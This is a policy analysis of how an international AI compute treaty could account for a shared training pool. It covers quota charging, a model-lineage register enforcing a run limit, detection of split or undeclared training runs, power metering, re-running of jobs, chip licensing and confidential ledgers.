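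A threshold works badly for a quota because compute below it goes uncounted. If the treaty charged modifiers only when they used more than one third of the original model's training compute, two companies could each add 1.9×10^24 FLOP to A's model, one after the other, and the quota would miss 3.8×10^24 FLOP. The agency should charge every modification, whatever its size, to the state that ordered it, and leave the charge for the original training with A. The Commission treats documentation similarly, requiring a new provider to describe only the modification.

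The one-third test could still help the agency decide which company is responsible for the modified model. All the compute counts toward the run limit, as it would under the recursive method in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), so the total for B's version is 8.5×10^24 FLOP. A modification that uses more than a third of the original's compute is therefore legal only if the original took less than 7.5×10^24 FLOP, because otherwise the total would exceed 10^25.

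### Control as a correction to user charging

Control can't be the only basis for charging compute. It leaves out abandoned work, is unclear when partners share control of a model, and depends on files that people can copy in secret. Chip time is easier to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how data centres could register their jobs, and how a trusted facility could rerun parts of a declared job to confirm that it took place.

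Control is more useful as a way to correct the initial charges. The agency would first charge the states whose users booked the computing hours. If an agreement gave one state's company sole control of a joint model, the agency would move the other partners' charges for that model to the company's state. It would do this once, when training ended, and would not adjust the charges if the model was later sold, released or stolen. If several partners could each use the model freely, or could use it only together, the charges would stay with the users' states.

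The correction has to be compulsory because A has no reason to accept another 0.4 voluntarily, even though user charging already lets partners agree on a different split. The correction should cover only the compute that went into the finished model. C would still be charged for the experiments its researchers ran, since they keep what they learned.

To prevent surprises, the partners would declare who would control the weights before the pool accepted a joint job, and A would need enough quota to cover it. In the example, A has room for 0.25 of C's 0.4. It could buy permits for the other 0.15, or its company could give C full copies of some of the models, with the right to use and retrain them. If those models accounted for 0.15 of C's compute, A would finish at exactly 3.0 and C at 0.25. C would then need to buy only 0.05, which B can spare.

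A's company might still hide an agreement and let C appear to own a model. If the agency missed the agreement, the compute would count against C's quota instead of A's. That would be unfair to C, but the compute would still be counted. If control were the only basis for charging, a developer that hid the owner well enough could keep the whole training run off every state's quota.

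## Stopping partners from adding up a run above the global limit

Suppose institutes in A, B and C take turns training one model in the pool. A's institute starts it with 4×10^24 FLOP, B's continues from A's weights with another 4×10^24, and C's finishes with 4×10^24 more. If each uses its state's normal share of the chips, the whole job takes about 60 days. C's stage uses a fifth of C's yearly quota, A's and B's stages use much smaller shares of theirs, and every stage is well under the run limit of 10^25 FLOP. But training the finished model took 1.2×10^25 FLOP in total, 20% more than the treaty allows.

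Charging the compute to different accounts wouldn't stop partners from jointly exceeding the run limit, because a quota only limits how much a state may use in a year. The run limit has to apply to the whole model lineage, meaning the model plus the earlier models and training stages it was made from. Everyone's training compute then counts toward the same total, regardless of their state, the building they use or the year.

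Scher and colleagues cite the usual arms control precedent, the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped each underground nuclear test by the United States and the Soviet Union at 150 kilotons. This precedent can mislead here because stages of training, unlike nuclear tests, add up. Each stage starts with the weights from the previous one, so ten stages that are each under the limit can together exceed it.

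### What the drafts add together

Scher and colleagues' draft sets a threshold of 10^24 FLOP for new training runs and 10^23 FLOP for post-training. Its articles on training and chips have no clause that adds successive runs together. A developer could pre-train a model with 9×10^23 FLOP, then post-train it five times with 9×10^22 FLOP each time. Every run would be below its threshold, but the total would be 1.35×10^24 FLOP.

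Inspectors might stop this by refusing to approve the third or fourth run in a sequence. A strict reader could also interpret the draft's broad definition of a training run as covering the whole sequence. But the limit shouldn't depend on an inspector remembering earlier applications, and runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval at all.

The separate post-training threshold makes sense because it also covers models from before the agreement, many of which were trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and are free to download. A plain cumulative limit would outlaw even the smallest change to such a model, and nobody could enforce that. Inspectors have a better chance of stopping large modifications.

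Aguirre's accounting method goes furthest in the other direction, since it counts a computation's whole causal history. It would catch the three institutes immediately. It also needs a stopping point, which could be a fixed date. If a developer can prove that a text existed before, say, September 2021, the treaty could accept the text without requiring an account of which models had influenced it. This would cover old books and web pages, but not anything written since.

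Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest a compromise that counts fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the compute that trained the original model, whether in one job or in several together. They base the figure on published scaling data, in which about 14.4% more training compute improves a model's error measure by 2%, roughly the smallest gain that can be distinguished from chance. They meant the rule for reporting thresholds. Under a ban, it would let a model trained with 10^25 FLOP receive almost 1.5×10^24 FLOP more without that compute being counted. The uncounted amount is modest, but the pool doesn't need to allow it because its operator already records every job.

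### A register of models

The treaty's agency could keep a register with an entry for each model and its accumulated FLOP. A job in the pool would go through these steps:

1. The user declares every model whose weights the job will start from, and every model that will supply training data.
2. The agency looks up the compute behind those models and adds the compute planned for the new job.
3. If the sum is above 10^25 FLOP, the operator refuses the job or offers a smaller one.
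4. While the job runs, the operator registers checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, with the FLOP used so far.
5. When the job ends, the agency replaces the planned figure with the measured one. The total stays with the weights from then on.

In units of 10^24 FLOP, the register would treat the three institutes like this:

| Job | Starts from | Planned | Total for the model | Decision |
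|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's stage | random weights | 4 | 4 | accept |
| B's stage | A's model | 4 | 8 | accept |
| C's stage | B's model | 4 | 12 | refuse |

C can still add 2 to B's model, start a new model with all 4, or go back to A's model and bring it to 8. It only loses the right to continue B's model past the limit.

The declaration is the weak step, because C's institute could load B's weights and tell the operator that it was starting from scratch. A digital fingerprint of each registered file would expose an exact copy, but altering a single weight changes the fingerprint. Inspectors could instead compare the weights directly, or look at the first few minutes of training. A language model with random weights does no better than guessing, so one that predicts text well from the first step must have started from trained weights. Scher and colleagues' draft already lets the technical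 body ask for checkpoints and the final model, which is the access such a test requires.

The register adds up a model's compute regardless of who the users are. But when the agency looks for undeclared links, it should treat companies under common control as one user, which the pool's customer checks make possible, and do the same for institutes with a joint project. Otherwise a developer could spread the stages of a run among subsidiaries, and this might go undetected if nobody compared their files.

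### Merged, distilled and parallel models

Successive stages are simple because each model has one parent. Developers also merge models, for example by averaging their weights, and they train several variants from the same base. The total for a model M should be

L(M) = the sum of F(j) over every job j in J(M)

where F(j) is the FLOP used in job j and J(M) is the set of all jobs that contributed to M. A job appears in the set once, even if it reached the model by two routes.

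Suppose the partners train a base model with 6×10^24 FLOP, and A, B and C each use another 2×10^24 FLOP to make a variant of it. The table, in units of 10^24 FLOP, applies the rule to these models and to some that the partners might make from them.

| Model | Jobs counted | Total | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's variant | 6 + 2 | 8 | yes |
| A's variant, with its weights rounded to shorter numbers | 6 + 2 | 8 | yes |
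| A's variant, enlarged and trained with another 1 | 6 + 2 + 1 | 9 | yes |
| A's and B's variants merged | 6 + 2 + 2 | 10 | yes, exactly |
| All three variants merged | 6 + 2 + 2 + 2 | 12 | no |
| New model that spends 1.5 learning from text by A's variant | 6 + 2 + 1.5 | 9.5 | yes |
| New model that spends 3 learning from the same text | 6 + 2 + 3 | 11 | no |

Adding the parents' totals would count the base twice. The merger of A's and B's variants would then total 16 and be banned, although it had received only 10.

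The three variants count separately toward the limit until somebody merges them, because until then none contains what the others learned. The same rule covers a mixture of experts whose developer trains the experts separately and joins them at the end. A harder case is a program that sends each question to whichever of several models suits it best. The models' weights stay separate, and it would hardly be practical to add up the compute behind every combination of models that a customer happens to use. But if a developer trains models specifically to divide the work between them, it is reasonable to treat them as one.

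For distillation, the table uses the rule chosen earlier for the invented treaty, which counts a teacher model's training compute if the same developer or a partner trained it. Pistillo and Villalobos would instead lower the threshold by up to a factor of ten for any model that learns from another, because they found examples of distilled models that took about a tenth of the compute of comparable or larger ones. Applied here, their proposal would cut the limit for a student to 10^24 FLOP and ban both new models in the table.

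A tenfold cut looks too severe as a general rule. In one experiment they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. But their method also covers teachers released openly by an unrelated developer, which the lineage total leaves out. A student of a strong open model may be much more capable than its total suggests, and the agency would have to allow for that when it revised the limit.

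A similar question arises when a developer enlarges a finished model by adding new, untrained parameters and continuing training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch, and they propose lowering the thresholds to match. The lineage total includes the compute used to train the smaller model but is not adjusted for the saving. An adjustment seems unnecessary because enlarging a model is one more improvement in training methods, and the drafts already provide for lower thresholds as methods improve.

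Rounding a model's weights to shorter numbers takes hardly any compute, so a rule that counted only the last job would give the copy a total near zero. EU practice offers some support for making the copy inherit the original's total. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission includes the original's compute when it decides whether rounded and distilled versions are general-purpose models. For distilled versions, this is hard to reconcile with the Commission's exclusion of a teacher model's training from the compute it counts.

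### Would inherited totals block harmless work?

A total that only rises will eventually reach the limit. How soon depends on whether developers work from the same model in parallel or one after another.

If a model has a total of 9×10^24 FLOP and a thousand hospitals each fine-tune their own copy with 10^22 FLOP, every copy ends at 9.01×10^24 FLOP, because the copies don't count against each other. Pistillo and Villalobos report that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training. Even at 1% per round, this model could go through eleven successive rounds of fine-tuning before reaching the limit.

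A developer that updates the same model every month has a bigger problem. At 10^23 FLOP a month, it reaches the limit after ten updates. It can then return to the original checkpoint and train on the year's new material in a single run of no more than 10^24 FLOP, or start again with a new model. Both options cost money and count against a quota, but neither is a disaster for an ordinary product.

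A developer may find that a model already at the limit gives out dangerous information and needs urgent repair. The treaty could permit up to 10^23 FLOP of approved repairs above the limit for each model, with repairs to its ancestors counting toward that allowance. Developers would be tempted to present improvements as repairs, but they would gain at most 1% of the run limit in extra compute.

Models that predate the treaty need a separate rule. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives the training compute of Llama 3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, as 3.8×10^25 FLOP. That is almost four times the invented limit, so strict inheritance would forbid any further training of the model. The treaty could copy Scher and colleagues, who set a separate ceiling for such models at a tenth of their main limit. Here that would be 10^24 FLOP. The ceiling should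 apply to a model's total later training, because otherwise developers could repeat the five post-training runs described earlier.

Registering every small change would overwhelm the agency. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed over a million models, including more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama. Jobs below 10^22 FLOP could therefore stay off the register until the resulting model is used in a larger job, when the user would declare all the earlier small jobs at once. The entry for a modified model can also be short, like the EU's documentation for such models, because the parent model already has an entry.

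### Detecting runs that nobody declared

Some users will split a training run without disclosing it. This resembles structuring in banking, in which a customer breaks up a large payment to stay below the amount that a bank must report. Seferis and Fist's AAAI conference paper, *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (2026), proposes a way for cloud companies to find split training runs. A developer might run the parts one after another, run them at the same time in different places, or disguise training as another kind of computing.

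Their method relies on several assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of the most advanced models.
- These companies know their customers. They also record how many chips each job uses, for how long, and how much data moves between machines.
- They can report large jobs to each other or to a regulator, with code numbers in place of customers' names.
- A developer wants its model within about 18 months. If splitting the run stretches this to three years or more, the method has succeeded, because the field will have moved on.

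The third assumption is the weakest. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that only parts of such reporting exist, and that the United States, the EU and China would need to coordinate. A compute treaty would supply the missing reporting and coordination.

In the first of the method's two stages, the cloud company sorts jobs. If the customer doesn't describe a job as training, the company compares the job's total operations, speed and data flow between machines with three thresholds. It counts a job above all three as training and a job above one or two as possible training, and excludes the rest. The threshold for operations has to be far below the legal one because the aim is to find fragments of a larger run. Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24 operations for a legal threshold of 10^26. The same ratio would give 10^23 FLOP for the pool.

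In the second stage, the company reviews one customer at a time, covering every period in which that customer had jobs. It separately totals the suspicious jobs that ran one after another and those that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, then totals combinations of the two kinds. If a total passes the legal threshold, or if the work is fast enough to pass it within three to four years, an inspector examines the jobs more closely.

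Seferis and Fist argue for their method but don't report testing it on real or simulated jobs. Their argument is convincing for parts that run in sequence, because splitting a run doesn't change its total compute. It is also fairly good for disguised jobs, because a developer can add fake activity but can't remove the operations that training needs. For parts that run at the same time, the method depends on the data they exchange, and Seferis and Fist admit that it would fail if the parts could train almost independently.

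Later training runs have weakened that last defence. The experiments Seferis and Fist discuss involved models of up to a billion parameters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 study of rules built into chips, notes that start-ups have since trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Rahman describes the larger Covenant-72B, whose developers compressed the data passing between sites by a factor of 146 with little loss of quality. Seferis and Fist expected that even a thousandfold cut would leave noticeable traffic at the largest scales. That may still be true, but it needs testing.

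Another weakness of the method is that it assesses each customer separately. Institutes A, B and C would count as three customers with 4×10^24 FLOP each, and none would pass the threshold for total compute. The speed test would flag them, but it would also flag nearly every other customer, because reaching 10^25 FLOP in three years takes only about 270 of the pool's chips at 40% utilisation. C's share alone is 4,000 chips.

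Inside the pool, the operator can do better by searching for shared files. If C's job loads weights that B's job saved, the two jobs belong to the same run, whatever names are on the bookings. The method of Seferis and Fist is more useful across facilities, where no single operator sees all the files.

### Training that continues outside the pool

Suppose A's institute trains a model in the pool with 8×10^24 FLOP, takes the weights home and adds another 4×10^24. A uses 1.5×10^26 FLOP a year outside the pool, enough to occupy about 12,000 H100-equivalents, so the second stage would take around ten days on that capacity. The pool's operator sees a legal job and a file leaving, and the operator of A's own data centre also sees a legal job if it starts its count at zero.

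The model's total therefore has to accompany the weights. When a weights file leaves the pool, the operator could issue a certificate with its entry number and total, and any declared data centre would ask for the certificate before training the weights further. A's government would be responsible for enforcing this in A, as H is in the pool. The agency would receive both reports and could stop the second job before it began.

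A state outside the treaty would have no reason to ask for a certificate, so the partners could agree to keep the weights of any model trained with more than, say, 5×10^24 FLOP in facilities that report to the agency. This would be a serious restriction because it would rule out open release of the partners' larger models. Without it, someone could copy the weights to a place abroad with enough chips and train the model past the run limit.

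The pool and an outside facility might also train one model at the same time. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training across several data centres from decentralised training on many scattered machines. Rahman cites a study that judged it feasible to connect 23 large data centres, together drawing 10 gigawatts, with 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Nobody could hide sites of that size, so the agency would know where to look and could add their shares together. With scattered machines, there may be no site to inspect and no single place to stop the run.

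### Clusters too small to monitor

Scher and colleagues chose their ceiling of 16 H100-equivalents for unmonitored clusters by considering models trained from scratch. At the rate they assume, a cluster of that size would take about twenty years to train one to the hypothetical limit of 10^25 FLOP.

Continuing to train an existing model is much quicker. If a model leaves the pool at 9.9×10^24 FLOP, the same small cluster can take it past the limit in 73 days. However, two years of work would add only 10^24 FLOP, or 10% of the limit. That excess is probably tolerable. If an agency disagreed, it might require certificates for models near the limit even on small clusters, though it would struggle to enforce this.

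Many small clusters working together are a greater concern. The draft forbids owners of unmonitored chips from combining them into larger clusters or moving them between sites to defeat monitoring. Its definition of a cluster covers chips "networked to perform workloads together", even if they are in different buildings. A set of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, also needs monitoring, however slow the chips are. These rules would already make a run spread over many small sites illegal, but inspectors would still have to find it.

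Rahman, who works at MIRI, the institute behind the draft, used a computer model to estimate how much compute such a run could use. The results suggest that a rich developer could pass both 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP within two years over ordinary internet connections, without any site exceeding the 16-chip ceiling. Costs rise steeply at larger scales. The resulting models would also be worse than ones trained centrally with the same compute, partly because small sites lack the memory for a model of the best size. The estimates extrapolate from published experiments to runs larger than anyone has tried, though Rahman generally chose assumptions unfavourable to the evader.

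Rahman's recommended countermeasures are tracking chips, protecting and rewarding whistleblowers, examining financial records, and setting thresholds for memory as well as speed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, because distributed training lets many sites carry out a single training run. Scher and colleagues would consider lowering the ceiling to eight H100-equivalents, though clusters that small would be even harder to find.

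*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the critic Mueller, who argues that AI compute is simply distributed computing and that governing it would take an unrealistic degree of control over computers in general. The study itself warns that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed methods keep improving. A run limit may therefore work only for a limited time, and a low one would probably fail first, because fewer hidden chips are enough to exceed it.

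The pool's partners have little reason to use a network of hidden sites. They already have 20,000 chips that can reach 10^25 FLOP in 15 days, and a hidden network would be slow and expensive by comparison. They are more likely to leave a parent model out of a declaration, which the register and its checks are meant to catch.

### Could the pool be exempt?

The partners might argue that a facility under international supervision should be free to train larger models than a private company can. If the treaty allowed this, they could use a full year of the pool's compute to train one model with 2.5×10^26 FLOP, 25 times the limit.

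Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty on a global compute cap comes close to such an arrangement. It would create an international agency to study highly powerful AI systems and learn how to control them. The agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. The treaty text doesn't expressly exempt the agency's own research from the cap of 10^24 FLOP. A related policy paper proposed an exempt joint laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium, but the treaty text doesn't include it.

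Scher and colleagues would grant exceptions according to the type of work. Their technical body could authorise and oversee runs above the limit for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. The United States and China could each veto an exception. Institutes using a shared facility would have to apply like anyone else.

The main objection to an exempt laboratory is that the danger doesn't depend on who does the training. The drafts limit compute because nobody, including an international laboratory, knows how to control a sufficiently powerful AI system. If training above the limit is safe, every government will want to do it for its own important projects, and if it isn't, the laboratory shouldn't do it either. A ban justified by the risk that the technology could kill everyone is also harder to defend in public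 if a few approved states are exempt.

This objection is strong if the worry is loss of control, but weaker for other dangers, such as a single government using a powerful model to dominate its neighbours, or companies cutting corners in a race. Several states watching one another in one building could reduce both of those dangers. Supporters can also argue that researchers won't learn to control stronger systems without building one. But these arguments give little support to exempting the invented pool, which trains commercial models for A's companies and whose partners joined to save money. Exempting all pools would also give every group of states a reason to build one, much as adding up members' run limits would.

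The run limit should therefore apply to the partners' combined compute, with exceptions only for particular runs. To request an exception, the partners would state the run's purpose and the most compute it could use. States outside the partnership should have the deciding votes, because they would share the danger without getting the model. A protein-folding model might qualify at 2×10^25 FLOP, but an order from three governments wouldn't be enough to qualify a general-purpose model.

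An approved model's compute total would stay on the register. At 2×10^25 FLOP, the model would already be over the limit, so nobody could train it further or use it as a teacher for a partner's model without another exception. The partners therefore couldn't get permission for a medical system and then turn it into a general one.

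## Metering the pool and reconciling its accounts

The agency has to know how much compute each job used, whichever state is charged for it. For the pool, it could keep a ledger that records every job, with charges that add up to the total compute the chips performed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the American research organisation RAND, calls this compute accounting. Inspectors measure a data centre's total compute and check whether the declared jobs account for nearly all of it. The paper is about rival states checking each other's data centres, and the ledger below extends the idea to one building whose users answer to different governments.

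### From booking to yearly balance

A job in the pool would go through five steps:

1. The user declares the customer, the state to charge, the number of chips, the dates, the number format, the models the job builds on and the planned FLOP.
2. Meters record the chip time. One chip working for one hour is a chip-hour. Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the units that feed each server, in packaging that shows any tampering.
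3. Inspectors check that the chips did the declared work, for instance by running parts of it again.
4. The agency converts the work into FLOP and debits the state's quota. It also updates the model's entry in the register, for the run limit.
5. At the end of the year, the agency adds up all the debits and compares them with the pool's measured total.

The pool's 20,000 chips provide about 175 million chip-hours a year. At 40% utilisation, each chip-hour yields about 1.42×10^18 FLOP, for an annual total of 2.5×10^26. If the debits came to only 2.4×10^26, the chips would have done 10^25 FLOP not recorded under any job, enough to train a model at the run limit. The agency could enter the difference in a suspense account, as bookkeepers do with money they can't yet classify, and look for the missing job.

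If the agency charged one of A's jobs to C by mistake, the totals would still match. Reconciliation detects missing compute and duplicate entries, but only the customer checks can detect a job recorded under the wrong name.

### Why a power meter can't simply count FLOP

Meters can count chip-hours fairly easily. Converting chip-hours into FLOP is much harder because, according to Baker and colleagues, a chip's utilisation can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%. Its power draw also depends on number format, memory traffic, temperature and clock speed. Baker and colleagues describe three ways around this problem.

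The simplest method is to assume that every declared job ran efficiently and work out how many chip-hours it should have needed. A's pre-training run of 6×10^24 FLOP used 10,000 chips for 17.6 days, or 4.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors assume 50% utilisation, the declared work should have needed only 3.4 million. A could have used the other 0.8 million for a further 1.5×10^24 FLOP, or its engineers may have run the job at an ordinary 40%. Inspectors can't rely on A's word, because a user that understates its utilisation gets uncounted compute. Baker and colleagues would base the assumed figure on what similar jobs have achieved, and help honest users reach it.

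Inspectors could instead estimate the operations from the power draw and the chip's energy efficiency. Recomputation would inflate the estimate, so the treaty would have to cap how much recomputation a user may claim. The remaining option is to compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern expected from the declared job, which requires good models of the job and the machine.

### What each check can find out

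| Check | Quantity of compute | Purpose of the work | Identity of the model | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | A ceiling, from the number of chips | Little, without records or interviews | Only with access to files | Usable now |
| Power meters | Chip-hours, and FLOP roughly | None on their own | None | Meters exist, but the conversion to FLOP is unsolved |
| Network taps | Data moved | Some, from the traffic | Possible if the tap can read the weights | Taps between chips need new hardware |
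| Re-running parts of a job | FLOP of the declared work | Yes | Yes | Needs a secure cluster and defences against faked records |
| Workload classification | None | Training or other work | None | Early experiments |
| Licences and FLOP caps in chips | The amount allowed | Only if the chip can check the code | Only with a link to the register | Experts disagree on whether it is feasible |

Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that most other methods will need years of research first, but argues that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. A treaty covering the pool could therefore begin with inspectors on site and replace some of them with instruments later.

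Re-running is the best way to tie a quantity of compute to a particular model. Inspectors pick random segments of a training run, repeat them from the saved checkpoints on chips they trust, and see whether they get approximately the same results. Suppose A's run has 10,000 segments and A has falsified 5% of them. If inspectors pick 60, the chance that they include at least one false segment is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

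Repeating 60 segments takes only 0.6% of the run's compute, or 3.6×10^22 FLOP, which the agency should record in a separate account instead of charging to A. Storage is a bigger burden, because 10,000 copies of a model with 10^11 parameters fill at least 2 petabytes. The calculation also assumes that a re-run exposes every false segment. A cheat might prepare convincing records of training that never took place, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an open problem.

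A successful re-run also shows only that the declared work was genuine. Inspectors still need meters to tell whether the chips did anything else.

Network taps record the data that passes between machines. Taps between individual chips could reveal a great deal, but Baker and colleagues warn that manufacturers would have to redesign hardware that often shares a package with the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a tap on every link between a data centre and the outside world, with a separate cluster to replay the recorded inputs and outputs. The tap makes the results of a secret job harder to smuggle out, though it doesn't directly prevent the job. In the pool, the same tap could check for weights leaving without the certificate that the register requires.

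*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also suggests limiting the speed of outside links so that they can carry text answers but not the much larger data exchanges needed for training. This would make it harder to use chips that supposedly serve customers as part of a training run elsewhere.

### Recognising training from its power use

Classification uses signals such as power draw to tell training from other work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a current probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded it idling, serving a small model and training one. A detector that had learned only from the permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in several ways. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, detectors on every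 chip in the pool would together give inspectors about 2,300 false alarms an hour, so they would need a much more selective detector. The recording of permitted work must also be trustworthy, because if the operator corrupts it, the detector can miss hidden training without warning.

One meter for a whole data centre would be simpler. Large training runs draw power in a regular rhythm, roughly one cycle a second, because the chips calculate and then pause to exchange results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method to find this rhythm even when it drifts. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate. In small-scale training, the most effective disguise they tried required 93% to 267% more compute to get the same result. They estimate that a day of observation would still catch at least 87% of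 runs using it. However, all the power data was simulated, and other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

Neither detector would help much with the pool's ledger while the pool only trains models, since every job would trigger both. If the partners also served finished models to customers, the detectors would be more useful, although they probably couldn't tell serving customers from generating synthetic data.

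### Chips that need a licence

A chip could also enforce a limit itself. Under offline licensing, it slows down or stops unless it regularly receives a new digital licence. With a FLOP cap, each licence would allow a fixed number of operations. If the agency gave each of A's 10,000 chips an allowance of 10^21 FLOP for a job, the job would stop at 10^25 FLOP, after about 29 days at the usual utilisation. But if A then got a second allowance and continued training the same model, the chips would start counting from zero, so the agency would have to check the register before issuing each licence.

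Al Ramiah and colleagues propose both tools and acknowledge that some of these hardware changes aren't ready to use. Security is the main difficulty. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities, found in 2024, in the security features that Intel and AMD use to protect data and verify a chip's software. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports no consensus on whether chips could ever verify an agreement between states. Optimistic experts estimate that chips able to do this would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production, while the most pessimistic call it impossible. The pool shouldn't depend on these features, though they could supplement the meters.

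### A job that both A and C report

Article 6 of the Paris Agreement has a useful method for preventing double counting when one country pays for an emissions cut in another. According to Homaio's *Article 6.2*, the seller adds the amount back to its emissions balance and the buyer deducts it from its own. These entries are called corresponding adjustments. CarbonNeutral's *Corresponding adjustments* describes them as double-entry bookkeeping, in which every change to one account has a matching change in another.

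Suppose C's institute books a run of 5×10^24 FLOP for a company in A that will keep the weights. C reports the job because its institute booked the chips, and A reports it because its company controls the model. The table shows how the agency would correct this double report, in units of 10^26 FLOP.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The states' own reports | 1.30 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2.55 |
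| Charges by booked hours | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Adjustment for control of the model | +0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Final charges | 1.30 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 2.50 |

The states' reports exceed the pool's measured total by 0.05, so the agency looks for a job number that appears twice. It then recalculates the charges from the booked hours and moves the job's charge from C to A, because only A's company controls the model. C's deduction and A's addition should have the same job number and date, and the ledger's software should reject either entry without the other. If C deducted the job and A never added it, the total charges would fall to 2.45.

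According to *How to operationalize accounting under Article 6 market mechanisms*, countries can apply these adjustments either to their emissions targets or to their measured emissions. Under the compute treaty, the agency could similarly move 0.05 of quota from A to C instead of changing the charges. Each state would have the same amount left either way.

The agency shouldn't mix the two methods within one transfer. If it raised A's charge and C's quota, both states would still have the right amount left, but the pool's charges would total 2.55 and no longer match the meters. The accounts would be clearer if the agency changed quotas only when states trade permits, and changed charges only when it corrects the record of a job.

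### How much error is acceptable?

If the pool's measured total is accurate to within 10%, the error could be as large as 2.5×10^25 FLOP a year, about 5% of the four states' combined quota. A yearly quota can probably tolerate this, especially if errors on different jobs partly cancel. It would still need a rule for close cases, since a 10% error in B's use of the pool is 0.075×10^26 FLOP, more than the 0.05×10^26 B has left.

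For the run limit, the same error is far too large. It could conceal two and a half models at the limit, or one model trained with two and a half times the limit. To rule out one undeclared model at the limit, the agency would have to account for all but 10^25 FLOP, or 4% of the pool's yearly total. A user continuing to train a model that already had 9×10^24 FLOP would need only 10^24 more to reach the limit, which is 0.4% of the yearly total. Training can also continue from one year into the next, so the agency shouldn't write off unexplained compute at the end of each year.

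Power meters alone are unlikely to be that accurate. Baker and colleagues think outside sensors best suit agreements that can accept significant error, and aim to detect thousands of chips working for several months. A run at the invented limit takes about 7 million chip-hours, or roughly 3,250 chips for 90 days, which is near the bottom of that range. The agency should therefore check each large job while it runs and use the yearly balance as a backup.

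A declared run needs a safety margin too. The table gives the highest total a user could report without risking a true total above 10^25 FLOP. This maximum depends on whether the treaty defines the error as a percentage of the reported total or of the true one.

| Uncertainty | Percentage of the reported figure | Percentage of the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1×10^24 | 9.0×10^24 |
| 30% | 7.7×10^24 | 7.0×10^24 |

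PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the European Commission's 30% margin is a percentage of the reported figure. Developers don't have to leave that margin between their estimate and the threshold. They must keep records of how they made their estimates and notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. If an underestimate delays the notification, the Commission can still ask for it later, but under the treaty the same mistake would produce a banned model, and deleting every copy might be impossible.

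A margin of 10% or less would suit the pool better. Reducing the uncertainty from 30% to 10% also lets an honest user train with 1.4×10^24 more FLOP (18%). The agency could let users choose between the wide margin with light checks and the narrow margin with re-running, which would give them a reason to accept closer inspection.

### Keeping code and data secret

Closer inspection risks exposing a developer's secrets, because re-running a job requires its code, data and checkpoints, which the developer may have spent years keeping from competitors. Baker and colleagues propose re-running jobs in a small cluster that both sides guard. The inspectors supply and secure the machines, so they can trust the results. The developer controls what leaves the building, so the inspectors can report a verdict without taking the weights out. Inspectors could read the meters' logs on site with the owner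 present, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear facilities.

Confidential computing could do some of this without a separate building. It lets two parties run a program they have both reviewed on data they keep hidden from each other, and they learn only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that some recent chips already support it, but doubts that the protection would hold against every state. A company in A would be unwise to rely on it to protect a valuable model if its competitors had government help.

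In a shared facility, the users also need protection from one another, since even a large booking can suggest that a company is about to release a model. The ledger should therefore have several levels of access:

- The public sees each state's yearly charge and the pool's measured total, published after the year ends.
- All treaty members also see the unexplained compute and the totals of models near the run limit, under code numbers.
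- The pool's partners see how many hours each of them has used, and the details of their own users' jobs.
- Only the agency's inspectors and a few of the operator's staff see customers' names and the full records of all jobs.
- Code, data and weights stay in the user's part of the pool or in the guarded cluster.

Outsiders could then check the sums without learning who trained what. They would have to trust the agency about individual jobs, so each member might have the right to send an inspector to audit a random sample of them under the same secrecy rules.

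### Is a shared site easier to check?

A shared facility is in some ways easier to monitor. Inspectors have one building to visit, one set of meters to maintain and one guarded cluster to pay for. They can shut everything down from one place if a serious doubt remains. The organisation that runs the machines is also separate from most of the people who use them, so a user who wanted to cheat would have to deceive or recruit the operator.

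People may be as useful as instruments for detecting hidden jobs. Baker and colleagues recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes, partly because large models involve so many people. Meta, for example, named 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models. If the pool's staff come from four countries, hiding a job from all of them would be difficult unless their governments were cooperating.

But the partner governments might cooperate to underreport the pool's compute, since less would then count against each one's quota. The agency should therefore appoint inspectors from outside the partnership. The pool will also have more customers and more kinds of job than a company's own data centre, so its normal pattern of power use will be harder to learn. Partners may refuse to give inspectors from a rival country access to their code.

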